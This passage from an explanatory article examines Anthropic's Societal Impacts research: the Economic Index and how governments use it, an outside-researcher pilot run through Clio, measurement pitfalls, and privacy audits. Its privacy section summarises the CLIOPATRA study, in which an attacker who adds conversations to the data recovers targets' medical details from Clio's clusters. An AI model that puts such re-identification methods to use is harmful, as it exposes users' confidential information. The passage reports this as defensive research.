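Most of the team's members told Field that they wanted more influence over Claude and products such as Claude Code. The guidance study, which came out less than five months later, is the best sign that they are getting it. The team found a problem in real use, helped make training data to address it, and measured the result in two named models. Anthropic also said it had begun to track related qualities, including honesty and respect for users' autonomy, in the system cards it publishes with new models.

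By November 2026 Anthropic was describing this as the team's normal practice. One well-documented case in a year is weak evidence for that, although companies make many small changes that they never write up.

Lack of time may keep such cases rare. Members told Field in 2025 that they had many more ideas than they could pursue, and changing Claude's training in response to a finding takes a lot of people. The guidance study has 24 authors, more than twice the size of the team when she visited. One of them, Alex Tamkin, had by then moved to the company's alignment team, where he works on making its models safer.

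## Does the evidence reach policymakers, and can they rely on it?

A better-trained Claude helps only the people who use it. To have a wider effect, the team needs governments to read its research and act on it. The Anthropic Economic Index is the best test of whether they do, because it covers jobs and growth, which governments already worry about.

The Index began as the economic study that Amodei suggested to Ganguli. Anthropic (2025) launched it in February 2025 under the names of Societal Impacts and Economic Research, with a first report on millions of Claude.ai conversations. ETCentric's *Anthropic Launches Economic Index to Track the AI Economy* (2025) noted that software development and technical writing were the dominant uses. The Index classed 57% of uses as augmentation, where people worked on a task with Claude, and 43% as automation, where they handed the task over.

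The Index has since grown. In September 2025 the team published its first analysis of how businesses use Claude through the API. Anthropic (2026), which covers use in November 2025, added measures of the skill involved, task complexity, Claude's autonomy, its success, and whether people were using it for work, study or personal matters. A public dashboard covers every US state and hundreds of occupations.

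All of this evidence describes what people ask Claude to do, but it doesn't show whether their employers then hired fewer people, which is what a labour minister would most like to know.

### Who has used the Index?

Officials have noticed the Index. In February 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cited its first paper in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), though his conclusions would have been the same without it. The paper appears in a footnote with three other studies, supporting a remark that AI can do, or may soon do, many economically valuable tasks. Barr used figures from the Census Bureau and the consultancy McKinsey for the share of businesses using AI, and a study of payroll records for the effect on young workers. He also argued that the AI boom was unlikely to justify lower interest rates,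 based on its effects on productivity, investment and energy.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) cited an Anthropic study of software development as evidence that automation, as opposed to assistance, makes up a larger share of agent use than of chatbot use. It also warned that the available evidence did not yet answer many of the most important policy questions, including whether AI was causing job losses, who was most at risk, how many new jobs would appear, how fast workers could move into them, and how the tasks within each occupation were changing. Anthropic's usage records help mainly with the last question. The others require data on workers and employers that Anthropic doesn't have.

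In April the Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic that envisages using the Index to study AI's effects on productivity and society, particularly in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Anthropic promised to share Index data, but the memorandum has no legal effect. It also covers Anthropic's possible expansion in Australia and ways to help the public service adopt AI, so the company supplying evidence on AI's benefits also has a commercial interest in the country.

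In June the UK government set up the AI Economics Institute to study AI's effects on the economy. The government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) includes a joint statement in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agree to share insights about AI use in Britain, building on what they have already published. The institute supplies evidence to policymaking departments but does not make policy itself.

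In March, nine US senators from both parties complained that federal data on AI "significantly lags behind" what non-governmental sources offer, according to Axios' *Bipartisan senators want better data on AI job disruption* (2026). The next month, one of them, Mark Warner, introduced the Workforce Transparency Act with Ted Budd. It would let companies send the Labor Department aggregate data on which tasks people use AI for, where they use it, and how that changes over time. Companies could include up to two years of past data, according to a summary from Warner's office, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).

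This is close to a description of the Index. Anthropic supports the bill, as do Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Perhaps the senators learned from the Index that such data could exist. But their announcement, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), doesn't mention the Index, and the bill has only been introduced and may not pass.

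No known decision by the American, British or Australian government is based on the Index. It appears in officials' footnotes and in their plans for collecting data, and it may have influenced what they think is worth measuring. This is progress along the team's chain of steps, but it falls short of better policy. Some influence would also be invisible, because an official who quietly dropped a bad idea after reading a report would leave no record of it.

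### Can anyone compare the companies' figures?

OpenAI also publishes studies of how people use ChatGPT, which could in principle correct for the peculiarities of Claude's users. If Claude is unusually popular with programmers, for example, the Index will exaggerate programming's share of AI use. The UK government observed that any single platform has "only a partial picture".

A difference between two companies' figures is hard to interpret. One company might count messages and another conversations. They might also treat business customers differently, or disagree on what counts as helping with a task rather than doing it. To check, outsiders need the exact instructions given to the classifying model, which they often don't have. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) chose to test Clio in their privacy paper, *CLIOPATRA*, partly because other companies had not documented their systems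 well enough, leaving out details such as the prompts.

It would help if each company ran its classifiers on the same public set of chats and published the results. Any differences between the results would then come from the methods. Until companies do this, governments can probably trust a large change in one company's figures, measured the same way each time, more than a gap between two companies' figures.

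### What does a company choose to publish?

Even if companies' figures were comparable, they would cover only the questions the companies had chosen to study. A company can mislead people without falsifying anything, by choosing questions likely to produce flattering answers, withholding an awkward result, or ceasing to collect the data.

Anthropic's evidence and its advocacy have also overlapped. The researchers wrote the Index's first paper with Amodei, Clark and Heck, who now runs the company's policy work. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) introduced the company's policy proposals with an Index finding that users were increasingly delegating whole tasks to Claude. Using evidence to argue for a policy is legitimate, but it gives officials a reason to want someone else to check the evidence.

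Anthropic also faces political pressure. When Field visited in 2025, the Trump administration had banned federal agencies from buying what it called "woke AI", and Anthropic had described its efforts to make Claude more politically neutral. The company had also publicly opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. That angered David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and Amodei then published a statement emphasising where Anthropic agreed with the administration. Field thought a particularly unwelcome report could upset this balance.

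However, the team has published failures of Anthropic's own classifiers. Ganguli says the leadership has always backed him, and McCain told Field he was "pretty surprised" at how open the team could be. These statements carry some weight, but both men were describing their employer, and Anthropic's press staff stayed with Field throughout her visit.

The published failures are better evidence, since they show that approval doesn't block all bad news. But they are fairly easy for Anthropic to publish, because it can fix a classifier and admitting the fault makes it look careful. The team's wellbeing study reported a drop in young adults' sense of capability, which comes closer to a criticism of the product itself. Still, outsiders can't know whether anyone has proposed a study that might show Claude harming a profitable group of customers.

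*Anthropic's quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, The Verge's December 2025 introduction to a podcast about the team, raised the possibility that the work would look good on paper "until the team quietly goes away", but the team is still publishing a year later.

The economists may face a harder test. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that he described this as part of weighing the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests. If the two conflict, what the company publishes will help show whether policymakers can rely on its research.

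### Letting outsiders ask the questions

The most direct answer to the objection is to let other people choose the questions. Anthropic (2026) tried this in a pilot with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic believes these groups were the first outsiders to run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

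The partnerships started in February 2026. Each group designed its own study, wrote its own facets and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations from April and May for each group. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code over a period that included the release of a new model. The samples covered individual users and left out business customers.

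The researchers never saw a conversation. They received only cluster descriptions and counts, after Anthropic's staff had read every cluster. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the contracts let the company review the work on four grounds:

- users' privacy
- information that could help people break Anthropic's usage policies
- the company's confidential information
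- the accuracy of the research

Anthropic had no other say over the content, and the groups were free to publish findings it disliked. Anthropic shared most of Clio's findings about misuse, but held back descriptions of how people got past the safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed or removed, and why.

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
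|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic removed completely. Cuts of this size would rarely overturn a finding about most conversations, but they could hide a rare problem.

The Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what data to share. That is better than leaving it to lawyers or the press office, since the team's reputation depends on its candour. But Anthropic employees still decided what outsiders could see of Anthropic's product. The company also paid for the Clio runs and chose the three groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them. A fair test of the arrangement would include a critic whom Anthropic hadn't picked.

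Stanford's main finding, according to Anthropic's summary, was that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes work. People were most likely to delegate consequential tasks when seeking professional guidance, especially on law or money, so regulators of legal or financial advice have good reason to read this study. In nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced instead of copying it.

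The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic reported on the pilot in August. Oxford found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. METR found signs that newer models save programmers more time. Its project overlapped with work by Anthropic's own economists, so the two teams can check each other's conclusions.

### When a badly worded facet misleads

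These results all depend on Claude's answers to the researchers' questions. Anthropic's guidance on reading the results gives the example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. Claude has to answer for every conversation, including those unrelated to running. It might answer that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. Clio would then put that person in a cluster of people who dislike running, and the cluster's description would not reveal the mistake.

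Clio can also overstate harms. If researchers define a facet as what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Clio will find a fault every time. Its instructions also encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly, which can exaggerate minor problems. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". An official who saw only the cluster names could easily conclude that Claude was behaving much worse than it was.

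Researchers normally catch such errors by reading some of the conversations, but Clio's privacy rules prevent this. Anthropic's staff rewrite their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new dataset needed another privacy review. They could check answers against real conversations in WildChat, but its users do more casual and creative things than Claude's users do, and some facets that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

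The facet that Anthropic removed from Oxford's results was probably a case of this. Anthropic "strongly suspected" that a badly phrased prompt had made the cluster descriptions misleading. It may well have been right to remove the facet, but nobody at Oxford could read the conversations to check. Reviewing for accuracy therefore gives the company a good deal of discretion, even though accuracy sounds like the most harmless of the four grounds for review.

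The accuracy figures in the original Clio paper don't settle the matter either, because they come from facets about a conversation's topic. The paper did not validate facets that require judging Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings, which Oxford was studying. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so its impression of one could have influenced its judgement of the other.

Stanford's "over half" needs similar care. An email to a colleague and a contract both affect someone else, but they are hardly equally serious, so the number could change a lot if the definition required serious consequences. Anthropic recommends giving Claude an explicit option to answer "nothing notable", using fixed categories to estimate how common something is, and using open-ended clusters only to understand what those categories contain. The same caution applies to the Index, because its newer measures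 also come from asking Claude questions about transcripts.

### Is the data private enough to share?

Letting outsiders read the conversations would solve much of this, but it would expose what people told Claude in confidence. Anthropic therefore has to show that even the summaries are safe to share. It gave the pilot's clusters to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. Anthropic reports that they identified nobody. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, but not to any person or organisation using it.

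Annamalai and colleagues reported a much less reassuring result in their paper for NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats mixed with artificial medical conversations. Their simulated attacker knew a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the target's medical details in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always right when confident. The success rate fell when more chats were included in the analysis. No real user's information was involved. The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described several protections it was exploring.

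The two results are compatible because the tests assumed different kinds of attacker. Imperial's specialists worked from finished clusters, as would anyone who downloaded the published data. The attacker in *CLIOPATRA* could influence the data before Clio analysed it. Anthropic had considered this possibility and judged it impractical, because it publishes the dates of a sample only afterwards, and an attacker's conversations would have to be randomly selected from an enormous amount of traffic and then pass automated and human review.

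Annamalai and colleagues reply that expanding the programme makes such an attacker more plausible, because outside researchers and people they know may learn about a study's design in advance. They also point to claims that malicious actors already send AI services huge numbers of automated conversations. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one today. They want formal privacy protection, which would mathematically limit how much the output can reveal about any one person.

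Anthropic has the stronger argument about the present risk to a particular user. The 65% figure applies only if the target's conversation is in the sample, and an attacker can't make Anthropic select it. But Annamalai and colleagues are right that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out their attack, and the risk will grow if Anthropic runs many more studies with many more partners. Anthropic could test this directly by planting artificial targets and attackers in its own system.

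For now, the team plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially. That should make people harder to identify, but it will also remove more of the small clusters, where a regulator might find the first signs of a rare harm.
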